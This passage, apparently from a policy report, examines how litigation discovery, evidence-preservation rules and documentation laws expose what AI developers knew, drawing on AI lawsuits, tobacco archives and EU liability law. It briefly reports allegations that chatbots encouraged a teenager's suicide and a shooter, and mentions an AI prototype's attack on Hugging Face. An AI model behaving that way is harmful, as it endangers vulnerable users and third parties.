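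Documents rarely explain everything, so lawyers can also question people under oath before trial, in a deposition. For example, an employee may have closed an alert without comment, as in the earlier audit trail example, and the lawyers can ask her why. Each deposition is normally limited to seven hours. The family can also require the company to choose someone to testify on its behalf about a subject, such as how it tests agents. Under the rules, an evasive answer counts as a failure to answer, and the judge can order the witness to answer the question.

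The developer may withhold confidential communications with its lawyers about legal advice, and most documents it prepared for the lawsuit. It has to describe what it is withholding so that the family can challenge a claim of privilege. Privilege doesn't cover the underlying facts, so an engineer can't hide a test result by emailing it to a lawyer. But if lawyers run the whole investigation of an accident, the developer may be able to keep its frankest analysis secret.

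A company can also lose privilege by relying on the protected material. In November 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ruled that OpenAI had done this in a copyright case and ordered it to hand over messages with its lawyers about why it had deleted two datasets of pirated books. OpenAI had given the court an explanation for the deletion and then tried to withdraw it. The company disagreed with the ruling and said it would appeal.

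The developer can also ask for a protective order, which limits who may read trade secrets or personal information. The order might let the family's lawyers and experts read the protected material but not the family, other victims or journalists. Documents generally become public only if a party files them in court or uses them at trial, and the judge may still seal them.

### What happens when evidence disappears

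Federal Rule 37(e) applies to lost electronic evidence only if a party should have preserved it for the lawsuit, failed to take reasonable steps to do so, and cannot restore or replace it. The judge's options then depend heavily on why the evidence was lost.

| What the judge finds | What the judge may do |
|---|---|
| The duty had not begun, or the party took reasonable steps | Nothing under this rule |
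| The loss harmed the other side | Order measures no greater than necessary to cure the harm, such as letting the jury hear about the loss |
| The party intended to deprive the other side of the evidence | Presume that the evidence was unfavorable, tell the jury that it may or must do so, dismiss the case, or enter judgment against the party |

In the hospital case, the missing evidence might be the agent's log. If an engineer carelessly erased it, the family could tell the jury that the log was gone and why it mattered, but the judge could not tell the jury to assume that the log would have hurt the developer's case. If an executive ordered the deletion to keep the log from the family, the judge could give that instruction, and it might well decide the lawsuit.

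The drafters reasoned that evidence lost through carelessness might have helped either side, so the loss proves nothing about its contents. That is logical, but it makes proof of motive very valuable, and a company rarely writes down that it is deleting something to win a lawsuit. *The Ubiquitous Role of the Specific “Intent to Deprive” Requirement* (Allman, 2024) describes the rule as a single standard for the federal courts, which had previously disagreed. Before 2015, some courts allowed the harsher instruction for negligence alone.

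Judges sometimes find intent. David Campbell, who had chaired the committee that wrote the rule, applied it in *Fast v. GoDaddy.com LLC et al* (US District Court for the District of Arizona, 2022). A former employee suing the company for discrimination had deleted Facebook posts and "unsent" private messages, and Campbell allowed the jury to draw a conclusion unfavorable to her. The preservation duty applies to plaintiffs too, so a family suing over a chatbot must keep the victim's phone.

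The rule also limits how much the retention periods in AI laws can help a plaintiff. Its drafters said that breaching another duty to keep information does not by itself prove that a party failed to take reasonable steps to preserve it for a lawsuit. If a developer deleted text that SB 53 required it to keep for five years, the state could seek any penalty the law allows, but the family would still have to satisfy Rule 37(e). The breach would, however, make it harder for the developer to describe the deletion as routine.

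Disobeying a court order to produce evidence is riskier for a company. The judge can then treat the disputed facts as established or hold the company in contempt. A clear order also makes it much harder for the company to argue about what it should have foreseen.

These are federal rules. Many of the lawsuits over chatbots and suicide are in California's state courts, which have their own discovery rules. Those rules also generally excuse the loss of electronic data through routine, good-faith deletion.

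### How two companies obtained books

Training data summaries group sources into broad categories. Discovery in *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a class action by authors, produced a much more exact account. Judge William Alsup's June 2025 order traces more than seven million pirated copies to three collections. Anthropic downloaded about 196,000 books from a dataset called Books3 in early 2021, at least five million from the pirate library LibGen in June 2021, and at least two million from another pirate library in 2022. It later bought millions of printed books, cut off their bindings and scanned them.

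The order also quotes internal communications about Anthropic's reasons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had written of avoiding the "legal/practice/business slog" of getting books lawfully. That phrase probably damaged Anthropic more than any number in the case, though neither the European template nor AB 2013 requires companies to disclose their reasons.

Alsup ruled that training a model on books was fair use, which copyright law allows without permission, and so was scanning books that Anthropic had bought. But he found that fair use did not excuse building a permanent library from pirated copies, which Anthropic argued it had acquired for lawful training. Before a trial on the pirated library, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of roughly 480,000 works. It described the settlement as resolving the authors' remaining "legacy claims". *Where US Courts Stand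 on AI Training* (The Rio Times, November 2026) dates the settlement's final approval to July 2026.

The settlement is 1,500 times the largest penalty for one violation of SB 53. Copyright law allows damages for every infringed work without proof of financial loss, so detailed records of downloads quickly led to a large liability. Damages would be harder to calculate for most injuries from unsafe AI.

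In *Kadrey v. Meta*, the internal messages were at least as embarrassing, but Meta won the main ruling. Lawyers for a group of authors found a 2023 message in which an engineer wrote that torrenting (a way of sharing large files) from a company laptop "doesn't feel right". Another document recorded that Meta's AI team had approval to use LibGen after an escalation to "MZ", which the authors took to mean Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive. Staff had described LibGen as a collection they knew to be pirated.

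Meta asked the court to keep much of this material secret. Judge Vince Chhabria refused in January 2025 because he thought the request was meant to avoid bad publicity and had little to do with protecting business secrets. The public could therefore read the messages months before he decided the main issue.

Meta argued that its training was fair use, and in June 2025 Chhabria agreed on the evidence before him. The authors had shown that Meta's staff knew the books were pirated, but they had offered almost no evidence that the training harmed the market for their own work. He stressed that he was not ruling Meta's conduct lawful in general, and a separate claim about sharing files during the downloads remained undecided. Outsiders could establish much of what Meta knew, but they could not hold it liable for the training.

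### Twenty million conversations

The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, and other news organizations later joined it. The plaintiffs needed OpenAI's training data to show what the company had copied and its logs to show what ChatGPT reproduced. OpenAI normally deleted a conversation within 30 days after a user erased it.

In May 2025, Wang ordered OpenAI to keep all output logs that it would otherwise delete. OpenAI objected that the order made it break its promises to users, but District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order in June, according to Law360. The order did not cover business customers on certain contracts. It stopped applying to new conversations in late September 2025, although OpenAI had to keep what it had already saved.

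The parties then disputed who could read the logs. The Times first asked for 120 million, and OpenAI offered a sample of 20 million, which it expected would take about 12 weeks to anonymize, according to The Decoder (2025). OpenAI later proposed to search the sample itself and hand over only the conversations that involved the publishers' work. Wang rejected this proposal in November and again in December, when she found that the logs were relevant and that several safeguards protected users' privacy, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Ordered to Hand Over 20M ChatGPT Logs*.

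OpenAI mainly argued that most of the conversations had nothing to do with the case. In its November objection, OpenAI (2025) wrote that the publishers had conceded that more than 99.99 percent of the logs were irrelevant to their claims about infringing outputs. By that figure, fewer than 2,000 of the 20 million logs could be relevant to those claims.

The argument supports protecting privacy more strongly than it supports using a small sample. If one conversation in 10,000 contained relevant output, a random sample of 20 million would include about 2,000, enough to estimate the rate to within about 5 percent. A sample of 200,000 would include about 20, and the estimate could be off by almost half. The irrelevant conversations also matter, because they are needed to calculate how often ChatGPT copies articles. A search by OpenAI would have been more private, but the publishers would have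 had to trust its choice of search terms, which might have missed close paraphrases.

Stein upheld Wang's orders on 5 January 2026. MLex's *OpenAI must produce 20m anonymized ChatGPT conversations to news outlets* (2026) quotes his finding that she had "adequately balanced" users' privacy against the documents' relevance. He also rejected the proposal to search the conversations first, according to ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*. OpenAI (2025) noted in its December objection that the same conversations went to authors suing in the combined case. Users were not parties to the lawsuit and had little say, even though anonymizing a conversation can't always hide who wrote it.

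In March, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs and parts of the journal of its president, Greg Brockman. The logs date from before OpenAI installed a filter to stop ChatGPT from repeating protected text, so they are better evidence of what the model did without the filter, which nobody could learn by testing ChatGPT today. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports that Wang postponed a decision on sanctions.

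On 9 July 2026, the publishers asked for sanctions against OpenAI. Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight* reports that they accuse the company of deleting conversation logs and concealing for two years that it had tools to search its training data and outputs for their work. The publishers cite an employee's deposition that they say contradicts OpenAI's earlier claims, according to *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI* (O'Brien and Noveck, 2026). OpenAI did not immediately respond to the reporters.

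These are one side's accusations. The publishers would have to prove intent to get the harshest sanctions for the deleted logs, and OpenAI's privacy promises offer an innocent explanation for at least some of the deletion. The alleged concealment would be harder to explain innocently if the deposition is as clear as the publishers claim. The combined lawsuits were still pending in November 2026 (Authors Alliance, *The Big Amici Party in the OpenAI Copyright Infringement Litigation*, November 2026).

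In November 2024, the publishers told the court that OpenAI engineers had erased search results from a computer the publishers' experts were using to examine training data. OpenAI recovered most of the files, but not the folder structure and file names needed to use them, so the experts had to repeat a week's work. The publishers did not think the erasure was deliberate, and OpenAI blamed a settings change that the publishers had requested. Because the experts could recreate the results, Rule 37(e) would probably not have applied.

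### Deaths, safety tests and warnings

Families who sue over a death often already have the chatbot conversations. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025, and his parents found months of exchanges with ChatGPT on his phone. These exchanges are strong evidence of what the model wrote, but much weaker evidence of what anyone at OpenAI knew.

According to Fortune (2025), the family alleges that OpenAI's systems detected how serious the conversations were and that the company did not end them. The original complaint says that software flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm. If OpenAI's logs confirm this, the next issue is whether any person saw the flags and what the company's rules required that person to do. An automatic score that nobody read would prove only that the company could have known how serious the conversations were.

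OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Adam's death. It argues that he misused the service and broke its terms, and that ChatGPT directed him more than 100 times to seek help, according to Stocktwits' *OpenAI Pushes Back In Teen Suicide Lawsuit*. OpenAI also argued that the complaint quoted conversations without enough context, and it filed the full transcripts under seal, according to Particle News' *OpenAI Disputes Liability in Teen Suicide Case*. Sealing the transcripts protects Adam's privacy but prevents the public from judging whose excerpts are more representative.

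Matthew and Maria Raine's *First Amended Complaint* (2025) against OpenAI includes claims of both negligence and strict product liability. OpenAI's care and foresight matter to the negligence claim. Under strict liability, a maker can owe damages for a defective design even if it was careful, so the family could win on that claim without establishing what OpenAI's staff knew.

The family's lawyer also accuses OpenAI of twice changing its Model Spec, the public document on how its models should behave, so that ChatGPT would engage with users on self-harm. Dated versions of the document can confirm what changed, but only internal messages or testimony can establish why, and whether anyone warned against it.

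Tech Justice Law Project's *Kristie Alice Carrier v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), a later lawsuit, is more specific about testing. It alleges that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, overruled his safety team and compressed months of GPT-4o tests into a single week. It quotes an employee admitting that staff planned the launch party before they knew the result. The quotation comes from a 2024 Washington Post article, in which OpenAI conceded that the launch had been stressful but denied cutting corners on safety. The claim therefore rests on press reports until discovery produces the test dates, the list of planned tests and the messages about the launch, which would settle most of it.

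A woman is suing OpenAI in Florida over a shooting at Florida State University in April 2025, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports the company's response that it could not have known his plans and had no duty to warn anyone in a way that could have prevented the attack. The chat logs could support or undermine the claim about what OpenAI could have known, but they can't settle whether it had a duty to warn, which is a legal question.

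Several similar suits against OpenAI have been joined in one proceeding in San Francisco since February 2026, according to the Tech Justice Law Project, which represents some plaintiffs. This should make discovery cheaper, since many families can use the same documents on how OpenAI tested GPT-4o.

Lawsuits against Character.AI, whose users talk to invented characters, did not get as far. Megan Garcia sued the company and Google in October 2024 after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, killed himself. She had his conversations with a character, including its last messages urging him to "come home". Character.AI expressed sorrow and pointed to new protections for minors, but argued that the First Amendment protected its chatbot's words. In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway declined to accept that argument at that early stage and let most of the case continue. In January 2026, the two companies agreed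 to settle with Garcia and several other families on private terms, so no jury heard what Character.AI's staff had known about the risk to children.

*Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Tech Policy Press, October 2026) reports that Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026 and that eight more attorneys general followed on 14 October. They allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. OpenAI cites its "industry-leading age-specific protections". The most useful evidence would be any internal estimate of harm to children from the same month as a public reassurance. States can usually demand documents before they sue, and they don't need a bereaved family to bring the case.

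### A diary in *Musk v. OpenAI*

Elon Musk, who helped found OpenAI, sued it in 2024, claiming that Altman and Brockman had betrayed its charitable purpose by turning it into a business. The case produced the most detailed public account so far of how executives at a leading AI laboratory make decisions.

Brockman's diary was the most revealing document. In November 2017, he wrote that the founders could not say they were committed to the nonprofit, because that would be "a lie" if they formed a for-profit company three months later. OpenAI replied that Musk's lawyers had quoted the diary selectively and that Musk had wanted a for-profit company under his control.

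In a deposition in October 2025, OpenAI's former chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, described a 52-page memo he had written for the independent directors before they dismissed Altman in 2023. In the memo, he accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying". Sutskever testified that he sent it as a disappearing email because he feared a leak, but a copy survived and became an exhibit. The memo concerned whether the board could trust the person in charge of releasing models, yet no system card or safety framework would have contained such a document. It was Sutskever's opinion, based partly on what colleagues had told him, and no court has ruled on whether it was fair.

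The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Altman and Musk testified at the trial, where witnesses described Altman's removal and emails, texts and diary entries became public. Gerrit De Vynck, a reporter, told PBS that the public also learned details of Altman's personal investments.

Musk nevertheless lost. On 18 May 2026, a nine-member advisory jury unanimously found that he had sued too late, and Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers agreed (Michigan Public, 2026). Neither the jury nor the judge decided whether Altman and Brockman had breached a charitable trust. The court also dismissed the claim against Microsoft, which welcomed the decision in a statement to Fortune (2026). Musk plans to appeal, according to Invezz's *Verdict delivered, cracks exposed* (2026).

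A failed lawsuit can still help others obtain evidence. After Musk's case made the diary public knowledge, the newspapers obtained parts of it for their own case. But few plaintiffs could afford what Musk spent, and he was interested in control and money. Safety decisions came up mainly where they supported one side's account.

### The tobacco archive

Tobacco litigation is the best example of discovery that informed the public for decades. Individual smokers had been suing since 1954, but the companies paid them nothing for forty years. In 1994, Minnesota and a health insurer sued the industry for the cost of treating smokers. Their lawyers sought the companies' internal research and marketing files and eventually obtained more than 30 million pages, including evidence that executives had privately acknowledged dangers they denied in public.

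The companies had marked many of the most damaging documents as privileged. Minnesota's courts found that the companies had abused the privilege and ordered the release of about 39,000 documents. In April 1998 the US Supreme Court declined to intervene, and the case settled the next month, just before the jury was due to begin deliberating.

The settlement required the companies to pay the state over $6 billion and kept the documents in a depository that anyone could visit. A settlement with 46 states later that year required the companies to put their documents online, and a federal judge extended that duty in 2006 after finding that the companies had deceived the public. The University of California, San Francisco, now keeps more than 14 million of the industry's documents in a searchable archive, which researchers still use.

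Publishing the memos about cigarettes required plaintiffs who wanted them public and could insist on it. A family in financial trouble may reasonably accept more money to keep quiet, while a state can make publication a condition of settling. The attorneys general suing OpenAI are therefore the most likely source of a similar archive for AI. They would have to ask for publication explicitly and protect users' conversations, which was hardly a problem with the cigarette memos.

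AI companies' records may also not last as long as tobacco researchers' paper reports, which sat in filing cabinets for decades. A company can set its chat software to delete messages after a month.

### Who can sue, and what survives

The New York Times spent $10.8 million on AI litigation in 2024, according to its annual results. Lawyers for injured people often work for a share of any award, so they choose cases likely to bring large damages. A near miss harms nobody, so almost nobody has a reason to sue over it, even if the company's messages about it are alarming. Users may also have agreed to arbitration, a private process that usually allows much less discovery.

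Delay is almost as serious a problem. Nearly three years after the Times sued, the parties are still arguing about evidence. A safety lawsuit on that schedule would reach trial several model generations later. The verdict could still compensate the victim and influence other companies, but it would come far too late to stop the model from being used.

Most civil cases settle before trial, leaving the public with only what the parties filed openly, which may be just the complaint and the company's denial. The *Bartz* settlement also required Anthropic to destroy its pirated books, subject to its duties to preserve evidence. That was a sensible remedy for the authors, but investigators can't examine the files once they are destroyed.

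A company's bankruptcy can also put evidence at risk. Character.AI announced its bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, according to Futurism's *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (October 2026). A US bankruptcy normally pauses lawsuits against the company, and people with claims have to compete with its other creditors. The duty to preserve records continues, but the staff who understood them may leave, and the company has little money to store them.

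Character.AI could sell its users' conversations as an asset. Forty-two state attorneys general objected, TechSpot reported in *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats* (November 2026). In early December, a buyer won the platform at auction with a bid of more than $32 million, subject to court approval. In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (December 2026), the company promised that user data will move with the service, except for the accounts and data of users under 18.

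That exclusion protects children's privacy, but the excluded conversations are the most relevant to lawsuits over harm to minors. They will presumably stay with a company that is closing down, and deleting them would be its cheapest option. A family may still have its own child's chats, but it probably can't show how often the same character had said similar things to other children. The bankruptcy court could solve this by ordering a neutral custodian to hold the conversations, staff messages and test records under seal until the claims end, and setting aside money to pay for it.

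### Europe's rule on withheld evidence

Most European countries have no equivalent of broad American discovery. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), will make it easier for injured people to get evidence, and it treats software, including AI, as a product. Its consolidated text covers products placed on the market or put into service from 9 December 2026, and older products remain under the old rules. The original wording was "after 9 December", which the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) corrected in May.

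Member states must write the directive into national law. According to Faegre Drinker (2026), they were at very different stages in June, and Hungary had finished.

Under Article 9 of the European Union's *Directive 2024/2853* (2024), a claimant must first present enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible. The court can then require the company to disclose relevant evidence at its disposal, limited to what is necessary and proportionate, with protection for trade secrets. An American document request generally covers documents that already exist, but the directive's introductory notes say that a company may have to create a new document by compiling or classifying its evidence. A court can also require the company to present technical evidence in a form that people can easily understand.

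Under Article 10, a product's defectiveness "shall be presumed" if the company fails to disclose relevant evidence as required. The presumption is mandatory, but the company can rebut it. The claimant does not have to prove that the company meant to hide anything, which is a major advantage over Rule 37(e).

| | US federal courts | Revised EU directive |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence available | Any relevant, nonprivileged material that is proportional to the case | Relevant evidence at the company's disposal, if necessary and proportionate |
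| Company withholds evidence | Judge may order disclosure, then punish disobedience | Court must presume a defect, unless the company rebuts it |
| Company has lost the evidence | Harshest measures require intent to deprive | Not clearly covered; national rules may apply |
| What the claimant must still prove | Depends on the claim | Damage and the causal link, sometimes with help from other presumptions |

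The directive's disclosure duty is weak when the evidence no longer exists. A company that deleted its logs a year before anyone was hurt could argue that they were not "at its disposal" when the court asked for them. The directive partly addresses this by saying that courts should presume a product defective if EU or national law required it to be able to log its operation and it lacked that ability. Once the AI Act's logging duty for high-risk systems begins in December 2027, a company that sold such a system that could not keep logs could be fined and also be at a disadvantage in every related injury claim.

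The directive also helps claimants when a company discloses everything but the evidence is too complex for them to use. If proving a defect or its link to the injury would be excessively difficult, the claimant need only show that the defect or link is likely. The introductory notes give machine learning as an example of such complexity, and the claimant does not have to explain how the model works.

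The European rule may nonetheless reveal less about what a developer knew, because liability under the directive does not depend on fault. A company can escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect at the time, but the test is the most advanced knowledge available anywhere, regardless of what its own staff believed. A developer with embarrassing messages might even choose to withhold them, accept the presumption and pay the victim compensation, in which case outsiders would learn almost nothing.

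The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognized psychological harm, and damage to private property or data. It compensates only natural persons, so Hugging Face could not use it to recover the cost of the July attack, and a newspaper could not use it against a developer that had copied its articles. Claims generally expire ten years after the product reaches the market, and a foreign provider's EU representative must keep the technical file for the same period.

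The European Commission proposed a separate AI liability directive in 2022 but withdrew it in 2025. The directive dealt with fault and would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called in October for a new law, while the center-right member Arba Kokalari replied that the AI Act was already a full rulebook. Kim van Sparrentak, a Green member, wants a new law to cover testing and development as well. The revised product directive would probably not cover a research prototype like the one that attacked Hugging Face, because OpenAI never put it on the market.

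## How documentation duties change what companies write and do

Anthropic's records of its book downloads led to a $1.5 billion settlement. Another developer could avoid a similar settlement by getting its data lawfully, or by keeping fewer records of how it got the data. Record-keeping duties leave companies with a similar choice. The best evidence on how companies choose comes from fields that have had such duties for longer.

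### Restaurant grades and hospital admissions

In January 1998, Los Angeles County introduced hygiene grades for restaurants to display in their windows. In *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (2003), the economists Ginger Zhe Jin and Phillip Leslie reported that inspection scores rose, customers paid more attention to hygiene, and hospital admissions for foodborne illness fell by about 20 percent. The basic logic behind the last figure is a double comparison:

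effect of grading = (F(LA) − F(CA)) − (D(LA) − D(CA))

F is the change in admissions for foodborne illness after grading began, D is the change for other digestive illnesses, and CA is California without Los Angeles. Subtracting F(CA) removes statewide trends. The second bracket removes anything that affected digestive admissions in Los Angeles generally, such as a hospital closing.

The result became the standard example of a disclosure law that works, and nearly 30 jurisdictions adopted restaurant grading after it appeared. In *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019) reproduced the illness result and then extended the hospital data from five years to 26. The longer series showed that a large salmonella outbreak had hit Southern California a few years before grading began and was fading by 1998. The original study had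 attributed the end of the outbreak to the grades. Ho and colleagues found almost the same "effect" when they applied the same method to neighboring counties without grades.

Jin and Leslie defended their conclusion in a 2019 reply, but acknowledged that the decline was not statistically significant compared with the rest of Southern California. This comparison is the most informative because those counties had the same outbreak. The grades might still have helped if restaurant chains cleaned up their kitchens across the whole region, but the evidence that fewer people fell ill is now weak.

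Ho and colleagues did not re-examine the other two findings, so the grades may well have raised inspection scores and changed where people ate. But even scores can mislead. *Fudging the Nudge* (2012), Ho's earlier study of more than 700,000 inspections in ten jurisdictions, concluded that New York's inspectors differed too much for its grades to be reliable. Like a higher inspection score, a longer system card or a better transparency score may be a sign of safer conduct, but researchers have to measure the conduct separately.

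### Hiring audits that few employers posted

New York City's Local Law 144 is a closer precedent because it concerns algorithms. Since July 2023, employers that rely on certain automated tools to hire or promote people have had to commission a yearly bias audit, post the results and notify applicants. For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students acting as job seekers checked the websites of 391 employers. They found audits from 18 employers (about 5 percent) and notices from 13 (about 3 percent).

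Those figures do not mean that 95 percent of employers broke the law. A tool is covered only if the employer relies on its score alone, gives the score more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions, including a human's. Two employers could therefore use identical software and only one would need an audit. Each employer decides for itself whether its tool is covered and does not have to publish that decision. An outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer is breaking the law, has no covered tool, or posted the audit somewhere hard to find. The researchers call this situation "null compliance".

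In the audits that employers did post, auditors divided each group's selection rate by the highest rate of any group. If a tool recommends 50 of every 100 men and 35 of every 100 women, the ratio for women is 0.7. American employers often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign, and nearly all the posted ratios were above that. The tools may have been fair, but employers with worse results also had good reason to keep them private. The maximum penalty for one continuing violation was $547,500 a year, while a discrimination lawsuit could cost far more.

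Enforcement did little to change this calculation. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the state comptroller called enforcement "ineffective" in December 2025. The city had reviewed 32 companies and found one breach, while the comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential breaches.

SB 53 gives AI developers similar discretion, since they judge for themselves whether a model is "substantially modified" or an incident is reportable. A simple remedy would be to require a company that claims an exemption to file a short, signed explanation. An investigator could later disprove a false explanation, but has no statement to check if the company files nothing.

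### The Nimrod safety case

In September 2006, a British Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan after leaking fuel met a hot pipe. All 14 people on board died. The aircraft had a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use. The safety case took nearly four years to write and cost more than £400,000, according to the official inquiry, as quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*.

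*The Nimrod Review* (2009), by Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the inquiry, found that the people who wrote the Nimrod aircraft's safety case had missed the danger that destroyed it. He described how this happened in a speech, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017). The defense ministry had outsourced the safety case to the manufacturers. Nobody who flew or maintained the aircraft at its home base took part, and few there knew the document existed. About 40 percent of the risks, including the fatal one, were still open or poorly controlled when officials signed off the safety case during a slide presentation.

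The people involved assumed from the start that an aircraft with 30 years of service was "safe anyway", so the task became a "paperwork and 'tick-box' exercise", according to an extract from the review in Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*. Haddon-Cave thought the document was worse than useless because it reassured people who might otherwise have looked for the fault.

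He still wanted to keep safety cases, but he proposed renaming them "risk cases" so that writers would look for dangers instead of defending a conclusion. He also proposed keeping them short and having front-line staff help write them. His advice would suit AI developers too, because the engineers who run a model's tests know which ones they rushed, and a policy team that writes the system card from the results may not.

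The Nimrod crash can't establish how often safety cases fail, because it was one disaster and inquiries don't examine the aircraft that a good safety case kept from crashing. Wider research is also thin. Sujan and colleagues (2016) cite studies that found little evidence about how well safety cases work as a tool for regulators.

### Decoupling and symbolic compliance

Sociologists have two related explanations for why paperwork can fail to change conduct. Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, argued that organizations adopt formal structures partly because society expects them. A hospital or school with the right committees and plans looks legitimate, which helps it survive. If those structures interfere with daily work, managers separate the two. In this process, called decoupling, the committee still meets but staff work as before.

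Lauren Edelman focused on vague laws. As Talking About Organizations' *Organizations and Law* explains, the US Civil Rights Act banned discrimination at work without clearly defining it, so employers had to work out what compliance meant. They wrote policies and set up grievance procedures, which Edelman called symbolic structures. She found that judges often came to accept these as evidence that an employer had obeyed the law, even where little had changed for workers. In this way, companies can gradually define what the law requires of them.

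If decoupling holds for AI, a developer will produce its risk assessment on time but make the release decision without it. An auditor could test this by checking, for each release, when the company set the launch date and when staff finished the assessment. If the company regularly set the date first and never moved it, the assessment probably had no influence.

Edelman's theory predicts that regulators and courts will adopt the industry's own idea of adequate safety. SB 53 partly did this from the start by requiring a kind of document that leading laboratories already published. The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex could take the process further. If California accepts OpenAI's reading of the company's own ambiguous framework, other developers will learn that they can decide what a promise means after making it.

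Under both theories, paperwork can still change what a company does. A safety team hired to write reports may gain influence inside the company, and a manager can find it awkward to overrule a written warning. The theories predict that such effects will be more common when outsiders check the work that the documents describe.

### What has changed at AI laboratories

The evidence that AI documentation duties have changed how companies behave is weak so far. Several developments look like effects of the duties, but other explanations fit some of them as well or better.

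| Change | What came before it | How strong is the link? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI published training data summaries in late July 2026 | EU fines were days away | Strong for publication; no evidence of better data practices |
| Anthropic issued its Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025 | SB 53 was about to take effect | Strong for the document; Anthropic already had a safety policy |
| OpenAI told the European Commission about the Hugging Face attack before the public knew | The EU's reporting duty had applied for almost a year | Plausible, but OpenAI might have done so anyway |
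| OpenAI told staff to pause an activity if they could not dismiss a severe alert within 30 minutes | The Hugging Face attack | Weak; the attack is a likelier cause |

The table shows more documents and faster notification, but no case of a developer running an extra safety test or delaying a model because it had to document the result. Such cases may exist unreported, since companies have little reason to announce that they noticed a danger because of a legally required form, but for now any evidence of them would be anecdotal.

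Researchers could learn more from the timing of system cards. Comparing publication delays before and after SB 53 took effect, and between companies above and below its revenue threshold, would be a crude version of the restaurant study, with the same weakness. Only a handful of companies are large enough to count, and in the same year they faced new European regulatory powers, lawsuits and several serious incidents.

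### Writing less, and writing for lawyers

The clearest evidence of defensive record-keeping at a company that owns a leading AI laboratory comes from antitrust cases against Google. For years, Google's internal chat deleted many messages after 24 hours unless an employee changed the setting, and the company let employees decide what to save even when it was being sued. Staff also learned to copy lawyers into sensitive emails, which could make them look privileged. In 2023, federal judge James Donato told a jury it could infer that deleted chats would have hurt Google's case, and the jury found against the company. Judge Amit Mehta criticized the same habits in 2024 but imposed no sanctions.

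These practices began in 2008, long before any AI safety law. They show how litigation can change a company's records, but they aren't evidence that SB 53 or the AI Act has had the same effect.

Former Meta researchers described something similar to a US Senate committee in September 2025. They alleged that after an employee leaked internal research in 2021, the company's lawyers became closely involved in studies of children's safety in virtual reality, and that staff were advised to involve lawyers and avoid words like "illegal". Meta said the researchers' examples were few and gave a false picture, and that it had approved nearly 180 studies on social issues, including young people's safety. The leak benefited the public, but if the researchers are right, it also made the company's records less candid.

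The evidence from AI laboratories is mostly anecdotal. Sutskever sent a disappearing email about Altman, for example, but he wasn't responding to a documentation law. There is no good public evidence that a laboratory has shortened its retention periods because of the new duties, and it is unknown how often developers simply copy a statute's wording into their frameworks.

Evidence of vague writing is easier to find. The largest developers' training data summaries scored poorly for usefulness, and by Zhu's strict measure, companies failed to identify most of the material changes to their safety frameworks. Legal caution is a plausible reason for both, but so are haste and a wish to keep secrets from competitors.

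Shen and colleagues describe a food labeling duty that made companies' conduct worse. After US law required labels to declare sesame as an allergen, more products listed it. Some bakers had added sesame on purpose, because declaring it was easier than keeping every trace out. People with the allergy then had fewer foods to choose from. An AI developer could similarly warn that every model might help with dangerous tasks. The warning would be true and legally useful, but nobody could tell from it which model to worry about.

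Lawmakers can limit defensive silence by requiring a few specific records to exist. For example, a release form could require the head of testing to sign a statement that the tests were adequate or that they were not, with a reason. Some people would sign under pressure, but they would at least know their name was attached to the answer.

### Employees who know which records exist

An employee can tell a regulator about a concern that nobody wrote down, or tell it which document to demand. A request for "the test report of 14 June" is much harder for a company to evade than a request for everything relevant.

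SB 53 forbids frontier developers to retaliate against certain employees for reporting that they reasonably believe the company has broken the law or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. These employees may report to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with power to investigate. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to the employee who made the report. If an employee sues and proves that the report contributed to a punishment, the company must show by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way without the report.

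The main weakness of the special whistleblower protection is that it covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, and not contractors. An engineer who manages computing bills and notices that three test runs are missing from a report would probably not be covered. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reported that late amendments had narrowed eligibility and weakened the safeguards that critics of the industry wanted. "Illusion" seems too strong, because California's general whistleblower law still protects other employees who report suspected illegality. But that law is less help when a danger is legal, and much of what can go wrong in an AI laboratory is still legal.

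The European AI Office opened a reporting tool in November 2025. People can write to it anonymously in any official EU language, attach documents and answer follow-up questions through a secure inbox. Since 2 August 2026, EU law has protected people who report breaches of the AI Act, including contractors and former staff, from retaliation. An engineer in San Francisco would find that protection hard to use against an American employer, so the tool's anonymity is probably more useful to most laboratory staff.

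### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

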